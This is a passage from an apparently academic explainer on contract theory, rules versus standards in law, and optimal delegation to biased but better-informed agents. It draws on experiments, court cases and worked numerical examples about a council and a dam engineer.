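Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, tested a simple version of the mechanism on students at the University of Melbourne, with 348 participants in the main sessions. In each round, a buyer and a seller traded a container that was worth either 70 or 20 to the buyer, and the buyer announced one of those values. If the seller accepted the announcement, the buyer paid half the announced value. If the seller challenged it, the buyer paid a fine of 25 and received a new offer, at 75 if the announcement was 70 or 25 if it was 20. If the buyer accepted the offer, the seller received both that price and the fine. If the buyer refused, they did not trade and the seller also paid 25.

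When both sides knew the value for certain, buyers with a container worth 70 should always have said so, but they lied 30.8 per cent of the time. The rate fell with practice but was still roughly 25 per cent over the last four of the ten rounds.

The later steps worked almost perfectly. Sellers challenged 93.4 per cent of the lies and only 4.1 per cent of the truthful announcements of 70. Buyers who had lied accepted the new offer, as the theory predicts, over 90 per cent of the time.

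The buyers lied because they did not trust the sellers to behave so sensibly. In further sessions with 90 people, Aghion and colleagues asked buyers how likely they thought a challenge was, and rewarded accurate answers. An honest buyer of a container worth 70 earns 35 if the seller accepts, but loses at least 25 after a challenge. A lying buyer earns 60 if the seller accepts, and can still earn 20 after a challenge. The following results combine these payoffs first with the buyers' average beliefs, and then with what sellers actually did.

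| | Buyers' average belief | Actual behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a challenge after telling the truth | 30.4% | 9.1% |
| Chance of a challenge after lying | 58.7% | 85.0% |
| Expected earnings from telling the truth | 16.8 | 29.5 |
| Expected earnings from lying | 36.5 | 26.0 |

Buyers earned slightly more by telling the truth, but the average buyer had reason to think that lying would earn more than twice as much. Of the honest announcements, 72.7 per cent came from buyers whose stated beliefs implied that they would have earned more by lying. Much of the honesty therefore seems to have come from a preference for telling the truth rather than from the fines. Buyers who always lied had no chance to learn that sellers rarely challenged honest announcements.

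Aghion and colleagues then removed the sellers' power to challenge an announcement of 70. In the second half of these sessions, buyers who knew the value for certain lied only 7.1 per cent of the time. This supports the idea that fear of unfair challenges had caused most of the lies. But the simpler mechanism would not work in a case like the controller's, where both parties have something to report.

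Lying became more common when there was a little uncertainty about the value. In some rounds, each trader received a separate signal that was correct 95 or 90 per cent of the time. The lying rate rose to 45.9 per cent with the 95 per cent signals and 52.2 per cent with the 90 per cent signals. Signals that were correct 99 per cent of the time led to about as many lies as the 95 per cent signals.

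Theory can explain why such small errors matter. Suppose a buyer sees a low signal, honestly announces 20, and then faces a challenge. If sellers challenge only when they think the buyer has lied, this seller must have seen a high signal. One of the two signals is wrong, and each is equally likely to be the wrong one, so the container is worth 45 on average. The buyer should therefore accept the offer at 25. But sellers who expect this can make money by challenging honest buyers, and the mechanism no longer distinguishes dishonest announcements from honest ones. In the experiment, sellers with a low signal challenged about a fifth of the announcements of 20 when signals were 95 or 90 per cent accurate, compared with 4.8 per cent when the value was certain.

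Maskin suggested to the experimenters, Aghion and colleagues, that people who design their own contract could discuss beforehand how they will play. That might reduce the fear of unfair challenges. The experimenters agreed that the point was important but did not test it.

### Retaliation

A buyer caught lying may also refuse the new offer out of anger. Aghion and colleagues had tried to rule this out by making the buyer give up 60 cents for every dollar that refusing took from the seller. They estimated from a related experiment that people would give up only 17 to 46 cents.

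In the controller example, retaliation is very cheap. The council has already paid its fine when it chooses whether to trade at 90, so refusing costs it only 10 more but turns the workshop's gain of 100 into a loss of 50. The council gives up about 7 cents for every dollar the workshop loses. A smaller lie makes retaliation even cheaper, because the new price must fall between the announced value and the true one, which leaves the council less to gain from trading.

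Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2014), in *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight*, found that people behave this way. In their experiment, sellers could work to raise the value of a good, and both parties knew that value. Buyers typically understated it by a small amount. When sellers challenged them, the buyers refused the new offer about 80 per cent of the time, so both sides paid fines and nobody traded. Sellers learned not to challenge small lies. When pairs could opt out of the mechanism, most did.

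Random mistakes cannot easily explain this result, since people who often refuse good offers by mistake should also often accept bad ones. A questionnaire participants had filled in two weeks earlier gives more direct evidence. Buyers who scored high on a tendency to retaliate were more likely to tell small lies.

Lower fines might have caused less anger, so Fehr and colleagues tried them. Buyers still refused 65 per cent of the offers that followed small lies, and only 34.5 per cent of announcements were truthful. 36 per cent of pairs chose to keep the mechanism. In another version, buyers got a better price for honesty. This reduced small lies, but only 35 per cent of pairs kept the mechanism.

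Fehr and colleagues published this research as *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (2021), which adds the desire to retaliate to the theory and uses it to design a new mechanism. As the online appendix explains, buyers will punish a challenge only if they are angry enough, and sellers will risk that punishment only if they are angry too. The new mechanism is therefore meant to make sellers feel wronged exactly when a buyer has lied, so that they want to challenge. Fehr and colleagues report high rates of truth-telling and efficiency. This result supports Maskin's view that better contracts are possible, but it also means the designer needs to know how the parties will feel as well as what they will earn.

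### When the theorem applies

Together, the theory and the experiments show that a contract need not fail just because the parties cannot describe the future. It can still work if they can foresee their payoffs, someone will enforce the contract, fines change their behaviour, and both parties know the facts when the time comes. If any of these conditions fails, the parties may need a simpler arrangement, such as giving one of them ownership.

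The assumption that people can foresee payoffs is a strong one when they are unaware of a possible event. The person who invested in Haiti overlooked both the possible revolution and the loss it would cause. Likewise, a council that has never thought of poisonous algae may not realize that low water could harm the town so much.

Fines have limits too. A party cannot pay more than it has, and an AI agent may not respond to fines at all.

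The requirement that both parties know the facts is hardest to meet when a principal hires an expert. The council could challenge the workshop's announcement about cost because it knew the true cost. But if the engineer reports that the spillway is sound, the council cannot tell whether to challenge the report, because it hired the engineer to find out. Maskin and Tirole conjecture that even in such cases, being unable to describe the future would add no further loss. But a contract that described every state would still have to deal with what only the engineer knows.

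## When is a precise rule better than a general standard?

Courts have much the same problem as the council. They must tell drivers how carefully to cross a railway without being able to describe every crossing in advance. In the 1920s, a train going at least 60 miles an hour killed Nathan Goodman as he drove his truck over a crossing in daylight. His widow argued that a building beside the line had blocked his view until he was about 20 feet from the first rail. A jury found for her, but the US Supreme Court reversed the judgment. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes (1927), in *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman*, wrote that a driver who cannot otherwise be sure whether a train is dangerously near must stop and get out of the vehicle. Juries generally decide what due care requires, but Holmes thought that when the right conduct was clear, courts should lay it down "once for all".

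Seven years later, the U.S. Supreme Court heard the case of John Pokora, an ice dealer who had to cross several tracks in Springfield, Illinois. Box cars on the first track blocked his view of the main line. Pokora stopped, looked and listened, heard no bell or whistle, and drove on. A passenger train hit him on the main line. The tracks were so close together that the front of his truck may already have been in the train's path by the time he could see past the box cars. The lower courts relied on Holmes's opinion and ruled against Pokora without letting a jury decide.

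Justice Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the Court, considered what would have happened if Pokora had got out to look. A train at 30 miles an hour covers a quarter of a mile in 30 seconds, so a train out of sight when he looked could have reached the crossing by the time he was driving again. The box cars might roll into the truck if he left it on the first track, and leaving it near the kerb would mean a longer walk back, making what he had seen even less useful. The Court sent the case back for a jury to decide whether he had been reasonably careful.

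Cardozo accepted some rules, and he thought Goodman's case had ended correctly because Goodman had 18 feet in which he could plainly see the train. But he objected to requiring drivers to get out and look. Drivers seldom do this, so the Court had no experience on which to base the rule, and getting out could be useless or dangerous at an unusual crossing. State courts also disagreed about the simpler precaution of stopping. Some, including Pennsylvania's, required every driver to stop, however clear the tracks were. Most required drivers to look and listen, and generally let the jury decide whether they should also have stopped.

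Holmes called his command a standard of conduct, but it was a rule in Kaplow's sense, because drivers could know what it required before they reached the tracks. "Reasonable caution" is a standard, and Pokora could not be sure what it required until a jury had decided.

### The cost of deciding early

Kaplow explains that rules usually take more work to create than standards, because the lawmaker has to determine the right answer beforehand. Standards usually take more work to use, because people must predict what an adjudicator will decide, and the adjudicator must then determine the answer for each case. The lawmaker writes a rule once, while the extra work of using a standard recurs, so the choice depends heavily on how often the situation arises.

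Suppose a rule costs 1,000,000 to write and 10 each time someone has to follow it. A standard costs 100,000 to write and 50 each time, which includes an average share of the cost of any court cases. For n acts, the total costs are

rule: 1,000,000 + 10n

standard: 100,000 + 50n.

The rule costs 900,000 more than the standard at the start and saves 40 per act, so the two break even at 900,000 ÷ 40 = 22,500 acts.

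| Number of acts | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000,200 | 101,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,010,000 | 150,000 |
| 22,500 | 1,225,000 | 1,225,000 |
| 100,000 | 2,000,000 | 5,100,000 |

A speed limit applies to millions of journeys, so it is worth studying carefully beforehand. An act that occurs only 20 times would cost about 50,000 per act under the rule and about 5,000 under the standard. Standards are therefore better for rare events, even those the lawmaker can foresee. The advantage is greater when there are thousands of different rare events, because the lawmaker would have to study all of them to write the rules, whereas adjudicators study only the ones that occur. Standards are also better for novel events, since nobody can write a rule for something they have not thought of.

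This arithmetic assumes that people behave equally well under both kinds of command, which they may not. Suppose factory owners want to release by-products into a river. Half of the by-products are harmless, and the other half do damage of 200, which the owner must pay for. Under a rule, an owner can look up a by-product on a list for 10. Under a standard, it costs 50 to get a reliable prediction of what a court will decide. An owner who would gain B from the release, where B is less than 200, has these options:

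| Owner's choice | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Do not release | 0 |
| Release without finding out | B − 100 |
| Find out, and release only if harmless | ½B − cost of finding out |

When finding out costs 10, it is the best choice for every owner who would gain between 20 and 180. When it costs 50, it is never better than both of the other choices. Under the standard, an owner who would gain 80 gives up a release that may well be harmless. An owner who would gain 120 goes ahead without finding out and causes damage of 200 half the time. The rule prevents both mistakes by making it cheap to find out what the law requires.

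According to Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, people often sort themselves by how much they stand to gain from an act. Those with little to gain do nothing, those with a lot to gain go ahead, and those in between pay to find out what the law requires. High spending on compliance may therefore mean that many people are learning something that changes what they do, rather than that the law is too complicated.

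### Detail is a separate choice

Rules can be subtle, though people often assume they are cruder than standards. Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* helps to show this with an example. A regulator wants airline pilots to retire when the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of replacing them. It could ban pilots from flying after their sixtieth birthday, as American regulators did in 1959. It could ban anyone who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident". Or it could publish tables that combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements, and ban every pilot with a disqualifying combination.

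The age limit and the tables are both rules, although the age limit takes one line and the tables might take a hundred pages. The ban on unreasonable risk is a standard, and it can also be simple or complex in practice. A busy official might check only a pilot's age and eyesight, while another might hear from several doctors and study every flight the pilot has made.

| | Little detail | A lot of detail |
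|---|---|---|
| Content fixed before people act | No pilots over 60 | Tables of medical and flying records |
| Content fixed after people act | A quick check for unreasonable risk | A full inquiry into unreasonable risk |

Kaplow points out that tax codes and many safety regulations are far more detailed than anything a jury would produce if asked to define a fair tax or a safe factory. A standard lets the adjudicator consider everything relevant but doesn't provide the time or money to do so. In an ordinary negligence case with modest stakes, for example, no one commissions extensive expert studies.

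The difference in timing is also a matter of degree. Suppose the law forbids releasing "hazardous" substances, and everyone knows that courts will rely on a recent government study of which substances are dangerous. The law is worded as a standard but works almost exactly like a rule. Past decisions can have the same effect. After a court rules on one kind of crossing, drivers at similar crossings know more about what "reasonable caution" means there.

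### Rules that catch the wrong cases

A rule is over-inclusive when it covers cases outside its purpose, and under-inclusive when it misses cases within it. The age limit grounds healthy pilots of 61 and lets some dangerous pilots of 58 keep flying. The economist Isaac Ehrlich and the legal scholar Richard Posner put this problem at the centre of their 1974 article *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*. A lawmaker can reduce such errors by making a rule more detailed, but adding detail takes effort, and at some point reducing the errors further isn't worth that effort.

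Diver distinguishes three qualities that a rule may lack. A rule is transparent if its words have a well-defined meaning for the people it addresses, accessible if they can apply it without much effort, and congruent if it produces the behaviour that the lawmaker wants. The age limit is transparent and accessible but not very congruent. The tables may be transparent and congruent, but they are hard to use. The ban on unreasonable risk looks congruent but is less transparent, because two examiners may disagree about the same pilot.

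Exceptions tend to bring the same problem back. If the regulator exempts "reasonably healthy" pilots from the age limit, it has to explain what that means. If it exempts those who can lift 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes, the test is clear but has little to do with flying. A list of factors such as age, alertness and experience adds little to the general standard unless the regulator also fixes the weight of each factor.

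A regulator might choose by comparing total costs, as in this invented example. Suppose 100 pilots reach sixty and ten of them are dangerous. Replacing a pilot costs 100,000, and a dangerous pilot who keeps flying causes accidents that cost 500,000 on average. The age limit also grounds the 90 safe pilots, at a needless cost of 9 million. Under the standard, an examiner reviews each pilot for 20,000 and misjudges a tenth of the safe pilots and a tenth of the dangerous ones. The reviews cost 2 million, nine safe pilots are grounded at a needless cost of 900,000, and one dangerous pilot keeps flying at a net cost of 400,000. The total is 3.3 million, so the standard is much better than the age limit. If each review cost 80,000, the total would be 9.3 million, and the age limit would be slightly better despite grounding all 90 safe pilots.

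The philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) that such errors come with having rules at all. A restaurant might ban dogs because they often annoy customers. The ban keeps out even a quiet dog and does nothing about a noisy child. If the staff admitted every quiet dog, they would be applying the ban's purpose, and the ban would make no difference. For Schauer, a rule matters only if people sometimes follow it when doing so goes against its purpose. The engineer who keeps the gates shut while the alga spreads is following a rule in this way.

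### Open texture

It can also be unclear whether a rule applies. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule banning vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is less clear whether it covers roller skates or a child's electric toy car. General words have clear cases, on which nearly everyone agrees, and doubtful ones, where somebody has to decide whether the word applies. Hart called this feature of language "open texture".

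H. L. A. Hart gave two reasons why lawmakers cannot remove the doubt by drafting more carefully: they cannot foresee every combination of facts, and their aims are partly unsettled. The lawmakers who banned vehicles from the park had decided that peace there mattered more than the convenience of motorists, but they had not considered whether it mattered more than the pleasure of children with toy cars. When that question arises, someone must settle the aim of the ban as well as the meaning of "vehicle".

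The council's difficulty with the alga is similar. The council wanted to save water for the town and keep it safe to drink, but it had never had to choose between them. Even an engineer who could read the members' minds when they signed would not have found an answer. A standard such as "due care for the town" looks attractive here because it leaves the choice open until someone can see what is at stake, but whoever applies it then decides part of what the town wants.

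### Predictability and restraint

The case for rules rests partly on distrust of the official who would apply a standard. A rule lets people plan, and it also limits what an official can do to them. Two of Diver's examples come from licensing in Oregon. In one, a judge stopped a liquor board from denying more applications under a vague "public interest" standard until it adopted written rules. In the other, a dental board lost a case in which it tried to revoke a dentist's licence for "unprofessional conduct", because neither the statute nor any rule had defined the term.

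Under a standard, even honest examiners may treat identical pilots differently, and pilots can't tell beforehand which examiner they will get. An official who is biased, or under pressure from a powerful applicant, can also conceal an unfair decision more easily under a standard than under an age limit, because anyone who sees the pilot's birth certificate can check whether the regulator applied the limit correctly.

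Officials can be too rigid as well. Diver also cites a federal court that required the Federal Communications Commission to consider requests for exceptions to its rules on radio frequencies. The right mix depends on which mistake is more likely and does more harm. A principal has reason to choose a standard if it doubts its own foresight but trusts the judgement of whoever will apply the command. A rule is safer when the principal doubts that judgement more than its own foresight, even if the rule will sometimes give the wrong result.

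### Leaving the details to litigation

Parties to a contract can choose standards on purpose. Commercial contracts often require "best efforts" or "reasonable" notice, although experienced lawyers could have written something more exact. Robert Scott and George Triantis explained why in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (2006). A precise term costs money to draft, while a vague term costs money mainly if the parties go to court. Most contracts never reach court, so the later cost may be small on average. By trial, the court also knows which of the many possible events happened.

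Suppose it would cost the council and the engineer 30,000 to replace "due care" with detailed instructions for every season. If a lawsuit over "due care" would cost them 400,000 and has a 5 per cent chance of happening, its expected cost is 20,000, so the vague term is cheaper. At a 10 per cent chance, the expected cost is 40,000, and they should pay for the detail. They can also combine rules and standards, for example by fixing water levels for ordinary seasons and requiring due care in an emergency. They can decide who must prove what in court, which affects the cost of a lawsuit and its likelihood.

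A court can also intervene when the contract is precise but circumstances have changed. In *Courts of Law and Unforeseen Contingencies*, Anderlini, Felli and Postlewaite model a court that can uphold or void a contract but cannot write new terms. The buyer is risk-neutral and the seller is risk-averse. If the court voids the contract after an unforeseen event, they can negotiate a new one.

Say the council agrees to pay a workshop 100 to make a gate for the dam. The workshop expects a cost of 70, but a steel embargo that neither side foresaw raises it to 400. The gate is worth 500 to the council, so it is still worth making.

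| | Workshop's gain | Council's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Court upholds the price of 100 | 100 − 400 = −300 | 500 − 100 = 400 |
| Court voids the contract, and the parties split the gain equally | 450 − 400 = 50 | 500 − 450 = 50 |

The workshop makes the gate in either case, and the total gain is 100. By voiding the contract, the court in effect insures the workshop against an event the parties could not have written into an insurance policy.

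The insurance weakens the incentive to invest. Suppose the workshop could buy a tool beforehand that would cut the cost of the gate by 20. If the price stays fixed, the workshop keeps the whole saving. If the court voids the contract, the parties split the saving when they renegotiate, and the workshop keeps only 10. This is the hold-up problem that reduced the miller's incentive to learn about new wheat. Anderlini and colleagues conclude that the best court voids contracts only when the unforeseen event imposes a large enough risk.

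American courts may also excuse a party when an unexpected event makes performance extremely burdensome or destroys the reason for the contract. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on business dealings, may excuse a seller if a war, an embargo or a local crop failure causes a severe shortage, but not merely because costs or market prices have risen. That rule would supply the hurricane clause missing from the order for 100 pounds of peas. The event does not always have to be impossible to foresee. After a fire on neighbouring land, a court let the US government cancel a contract for cutting timber because the parties had not considered such damage, whether or not they should have.

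The model helps explain this practice, but it makes the court's job fairly easy by assuming that the court can tell when an unforeseen event has occurred and wants what the parties wanted when they signed. Anderlini and colleagues acknowledge that in such a simple setting, the parties could try to get the same result through private arrangements. A public court has a stronger advantage when one party knows more than the other at the start. The court in the model can only void or uphold the contract, so it leaves the parties to choose new terms, which is the hardest part of filling the gap.

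### When only one side knows the cost

A standard of reasonable care often depends on what care would cost, and the person under the standard may be the only one who knows that cost. Suppose a chimney filter would prevent damage of 100 at each factory, and costs 60 at half of the factories and 140 at the rest. Ideally, only the low-cost factories would fit one. A rule that every factory must fit a filter wastes 40 at each high-cost factory, or 20 per factory on average.

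A standard could require a filter only where the cost is reasonable. A high-cost factory then spends 20 on an engineer's report to prove its case. But a low-cost factory may be able to buy a false report for 30 instead of a filter for 60. If the court believes the report, the factory has wasted 30, and society also loses the 40 by which the filter's benefit exceeds its cost. The average loss is then (20 + 70) ÷ 2 = 45, more than twice the loss under the crude rule. If a convincing false report cost 80, the low-cost factories would fit the filters, the average loss would fall to 10, and the standard would be better. Whether the rule or the standard is better depends on how well the court can tell a true report from a false one.

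Honest parties can waste money in this way as well. Kaplow notes that litigants often spend too much on influencing a decision, because winning is worth more to them than a more accurate decision is worth to everyone else. Rules create a similar problem, since people devise complicated schemes to get around simple tax laws, and a factory that knows exactly which substances are listed can switch to a harmful one that is not. A standard makes switching riskier, because a court can later decide that the new substance was hazardous too.

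### A judge who arrives later

A standard such as "Run the dam with due care for the town" covers algae, shaking hinges and anything else that may happen, and the council can write it in an afternoon. But it postpones the question of what due care requires until a judge or arbitrator can see the event. The delay is an advantage only if the judge or arbitrator can answer the question better than the council could have.

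A standard requires a competent judge. In Pokora's case, the jury had to assess a precaution that most adults could picture for themselves. It is much harder to judge whether a release of water would have removed enough of an unknown alga, and the judge may have to choose between two expert witnesses without being able to follow either. If judges do little better than chance on such questions, a standard costs more than a rule and may not produce better decisions.

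Even a competent judge needs evidence of whether the hinges shook, and replacing the rule "open the gates if the hinges shake" with the standard "due care" does not provide it. The judge also knows the outcome, so if the town flooded, the danger may look more obvious in court than it did at the dam. An engineer who expects this may take wasteful precautions.

The engineer has to act in August, but a court may not rule on whether the standard was met until the following spring. Until then, the standard can influence the engineer only through a guess about what the court will decide. A good guess may be enough, and so may the engineer's own wish to do the job well. But if the guess is wrong, the court can at best order compensation, and no payment to Nathan Goodman's widow could have brought him back. For some harms, the principal can have the judgement made earlier by requiring the agent to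 apply for a permit before acting, but this prevents the quick response that was one reason for leaving the matter to the agent.

Later cases benefit more than the first one. Once a court has ruled that a careful engineer would have flushed out the alga, other engineers know what to do, and a lawmaker may turn the ruling into a rule if the alga keeps coming back. But this learning helps only if similar events recur and the town can survive the first one.

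A principal who chooses a rule still needs someone who can notice when it has stopped making sense and has the power to change it. Holmes's rule stayed in force for seven years before the Court limited it, and by then the lower courts had used it against Pokora.

Often only the agent is competent, informed and present. A legislature that tells an expert agency to regulate "in the public interest" relies first on the agency's own view of what that means, and a company that gives an AI system a general standard relies on the system's. Similarly, if the judge has to accept the engineer's account of what was reasonable, the council has left the decision to the engineer, even though the contract gives a court final authority.

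## How much freedom should a better-informed agent be given?

A council that cannot judge the engineer's reasons can still limit the engineer's choices, for example by capping releases at 90 cubic metres a second. Economists call how to set such limits the delegation problem, and they usually trace it to Bengt Holmström's 1977 work.

The agent knows the state of the world but has a bias, meaning it prefers a different action from the one the principal would choose with the same information. The principal cannot correct the bias with bonuses or fines, so a contract like Maskin's is not available, and the principal can only choose which actions to put in the delegation set. Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo (2025), in *Generalized Delegation*, treat this lack of payments as the defining feature of the problem. Economists have used the problem to study limits on tariffs, government budgets and regulated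 firms.

### Where to put the cap

Suppose the right release in any week is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 cubic metres a second. Only the engineer can see what it is. People blame the engineer for floods but not for shortages, so the engineer always wants to release somewhat more than the council would.

If we count water in hundreds of cubic metres, the right release θ lies between 0 and 1. The council wants to release θ and the engineer wants to release θ + b, where b is the bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual release and the one it wants, so an error twice as large is four times as bad.

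If the council sets a cap of c, the engineer releases θ + b when the cap allows it and c when it does not. The council loses b² in weeks when θ is below c − b, and (c − θ)² in the rest. Its expected loss is therefore

b²(c − b) + ⅓[(1 − c)³ + b³].

Raising the cap changes this loss at the rate b² − (1 − c)², which is zero when

c = 1 − b.

With that cap, the expected loss is b² − (4/3)b³.

This cap stops the engineer from releasing more when θ is between 1 − 2b and 1, and it equals the average of that range. When the engineer releases the maximum, the council can infer only that θ is somewhere in the range, and the average is the best single release for the whole range.

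The formula holds for a bias of up to 1/2. At that point the engineer never wants to release less than 50 cubic metres, and the cap is also 50, so the engineer releases 50 every week. The council would choose the same amount if it had no information.

| Bias (b) | Best cap | Loss with the best cap | Loss with full freedom | Loss with no freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0087 | 0.010 | 0.083 |
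| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.042 | 0.063 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.16 | 0.083 |

When the bias is 0.1, nearly all of the benefit comes from letting the engineer decide, and little from the cap. When the bias is 0.4, giving the engineer full freedom is almost twice as bad as giving none, and delegating with even the best cap is only slightly better than not delegating.

More complicated limits would not help in this case. The council does not need a minimum, because the engineer never wants to release too little. Suppose the council banned releases between two permitted amounts a distance g apart. In weeks when the engineer wanted an amount in between, he would choose the nearer permitted amount, which would sometimes be higher and sometimes lower than the one he wanted. The average release would still be too high by b, and the extra variation would add g²/12 to the council's loss in those weeks.

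The council could also try to discourage large releases by making them risky, for example by letting a lottery decide the exact amount. *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) proved that this does not help either, because the added risk harms the council more than the lower average release benefits it.

A cap can also work when the agent makes contracts with other people. In *Delegated Contracting*, Thereze and Vaidya (2026) consider an organisation that buys goods through a division that likes to spend too much. Under their assumptions, the organisation should let the division offer suppliers any terms that keep expected spending below a limit.

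### Allies and uncertainty

Researchers use the term "ally principle" for two claims, that a principal prefers to appoint a less biased agent and that it gives a less biased agent more freedom. Both hold in this model, since the council's loss shrinks and the cap rises as b falls from 1/2 towards zero.

According to the uncertainty principle, delegation becomes more attractive as the principal becomes less sure about the state. Suppose the right release lies between 25 and 75 cubic metres in a region with steady weather and between 0 and 100 in a region with variable weather. The engineer's bias is 10 in both.

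| | Steady weather | Variable weather |
|---|---|---|
| Best cap | 65 | 90 |
| Releases the engineer may actually choose | 35 to 65 | 10 to 90 |
| Loss with no freedom | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| Loss with the best cap | 0.0073 | 0.0087 |
| Gain from delegating | 0.014 | 0.075 |

Variable weather makes the council slightly worse off when it delegates, but much worse off when it does not.

This principle does not always hold. Holmström showed that greater uncertainty leads to more freedom when losses are quadratic, but may not with other kinds of loss. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) gives an example with three states, not all equally likely, in which greater uncertainty makes delegation less valuable.

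In *Spatial Models of Delegation*, Bendor and Meirowitz (2004) found that surprisingly few results depend on the risk aversion that squared losses give the principal. Many more depend on the assumption that uncertainty is the same for every policy. In the dam example, the engineer needs only a single number to know how good every possible release would be. In practice, an engineer may know a great deal about ordinary releases and very little about what would happen if someone drained the reservoir.

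### Why not just ask for advice?

The council could keep the decision and ask the engineer what the right release is. But if it believed exact reports, the engineer would add 10 to each one. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that a biased adviser in this position reveals only a range containing the true value, and that the advice is more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer.

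With a bias of 10, the engineer can credibly report only whether the right release is below or above 30. The council then releases 15 or 65, the midpoints of the two ranges. An engineer who sees that the right release is exactly 30 wants 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. The engineer prefers 15 when the right release is below 30 and 65 when it is above 30, and so has no reason to lie.

If the council relies on the engineer's advice, the expected loss is 0.031, over three times the loss with the best cap. The council can then be wrong by as much as 35, whereas an engineer with full freedom always releases 10 too much. A single report from the engineer becomes useless once the bias reaches 25, but a cap remains worthwhile until the bias reaches 50.

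In *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002), Dessein showed that a principal does better by delegating control to a better-informed agent than by asking the agent for advice, unless their conflict of interest is large relative to the principal's uncertainty. Keeping a veto over the agent's decisions typically makes the principal worse off, except when the conflict is extreme.

A neutral mediator can improve the advice by sometimes changing it at random before passing it on. This reduces the engineer's influence on the release, and so the temptation to exaggerate. Goltsman and colleagues proved that the council's loss with a mediator is still at least b(1 − b)/3. This minimum is b(1 − 2b)²/3 more than the loss with the best cap, so the cap is better for every bias b between 0 and 1/2.

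Delegation has this advantage because the council gives up the power to react. When the engineer releases 60, the council can work out that 50 was the right amount and would like to reduce the release. But an engineer who expected a cut would start with a higher figure, and the council could no longer infer the right amount. The council therefore has to commit to leaving permitted choices alone, even when it can see they are too high.

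People are more reluctant to delegate than this comparison suggests they should be. In *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) had 466 participants at the University of Amsterdam play managers and workers. Managers could choose among three projects, but only workers knew which of four states had occurred. In three of the states both sides wanted the same project, and in the fourth they wanted opposite ones. The experiment varied how likely the fourth state was.

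| Chance that interests agree | Projects allowed, when managers had to delegate | Managers who kept the decision, when they had a choice |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2.6 | 63% |
| 60% | 1.9 | 65% |
| 40% | 1.7 | 71% |

Managers who had to delegate gave less freedom when interests were less likely to agree, as the ally principle predicts, although the drop from 1.9 to 1.7 was not statistically significant by itself. When managers could choose, most preferred asking for advice to delegating. This was not obviously a mistake, because they earned more with advice than with delegation at the middle level of agreement and about as much at the other two.

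The advice was useful because workers mostly told the truth when their interests matched the principal's and lied only when those interests conflicted. But the engineer wants a larger release every week and so always has a reason to exaggerate. The experiment is therefore good evidence about advisers whose interests only occasionally conflict with the principal's, but weaker evidence about advisers with a constant bias.

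### When a menu is better than a range

A cap works well when the right release can take any value in a range. Suppose instead that the right release is always 0, 50 or 100, and that the engineer wants to release 20 more than that. Under a cap, the engineer would release 20 in weeks when the right amount is 0. If the council permits only 0, 50 and 100, the engineer will always choose the right amount, because it is the permitted option closest to what the engineer wants.

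Anesi and Seidmann use juries to illustrate the value of ruling out compromises. Jurors who cannot decide about murder may convict of manslaughter in order to reach a verdict. Judges therefore instruct them to convict on a charge only if they agree that the defendant committed that offence.

With a bias of 30, the menu of 0, 50 and 100 no longer works. When the right release is 0, the engineer wants 30, which is closer to 50 than to 0. The best menu is now about 3, 57 and 103, which makes the engineer just willing to choose the lowest option when it is needed. With a bias of 35, the best menu is about 7, 63 and 107. The council still does better with a less biased engineer, but it responds to a small increase in bias by moving the options upwards, and removes one only when the bias reaches 50.

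The council may even prefer a less expert engineer. Suppose the right release is 0, 30, 60 or 90, each equally likely, and the engineer wants to release 30 more. If the engineer can tell all four cases apart, the council does best to offer the options 15, 45, 75 and 105. The engineer then always releases 15 too much, for a loss of 0.0225. If the engineer cannot distinguish 30 from 60, the council can offer 7.5, 52.5 and 97.5, and the loss falls to about 0.017. This engineer releases 22.5 too much when the right release is 30, but is off by only 7.5 in the other three cases. Anesi and Seidmann show that when there are at least four states, some less expert agent is better than the expert at every intermediate level of bias.

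Gaps can also help when the agent reacts too little. Suppose the right release is again anywhere from 0 to 100, but the engineer dislikes change and wants to move only a fifth as far from 50 as the council would, which keeps releases between 40 and 60. If the engineer has full freedom, the council's loss is 0.053. If the council permits only 25 and 75, the engineer chooses 25 when the right release is below 50 and 75 when it is above, and the loss falls to 0.021.

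Amador and colleagues worked out general conditions under which it is best to let the agent choose from a range, a few separate options, or a mixture of the two. A hospital can offer separate options by requiring volunteers to choose from fixed shifts, and a charity can do so by suggesting a few donation amounts.

### Agents who still have to learn

The engineer in the standard model already knows the right release. If learning it takes work, the council also has to give the engineer a reason to do that work. Aghion and Tirole found that agents try harder to learn when they are more likely to get their way. In *Benefiting from Bias*, Ball and Gao (2024) asked which actions a principal should permit when the agent must work to become informed.

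When the bias is small, the best set has a cap and a gap around the action the agent would choose without learning anything. An engineer with a bias of 10 who has not studied the river would release 60, which is 10 more than the average right amount of 50. If the council bans releases between 51 and 70, an uninformed engineer has to settle for 51. That is almost ideal for the council but disappointing for the engineer, who now has more reason to study the river.

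An unbiased engineer would be harder to motivate in this way. Without studying the river, that engineer would release 50, which is also what an uninformed council wants. Banning 50 would therefore hurt the council as much as the engineer whenever the engineer failed to learn the right amount. Ball and Gao prove that, for a range of learning costs, the principal does better with a slightly biased agent than with an unbiased one. This is an exception to the ally principle, but it does not justify appointing someone with a large bias.

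### Delegating to opponents

Gersen and Vermeule (2012) go further in *Delegating to Enemies*, arguing that the ally principle is sometimes backwards and that principals may reasonably give power to agents who disagree with them or whose preferences are uncertain. They call this the enemy principle and present it as a special case alongside the ally principle, not a replacement for it.

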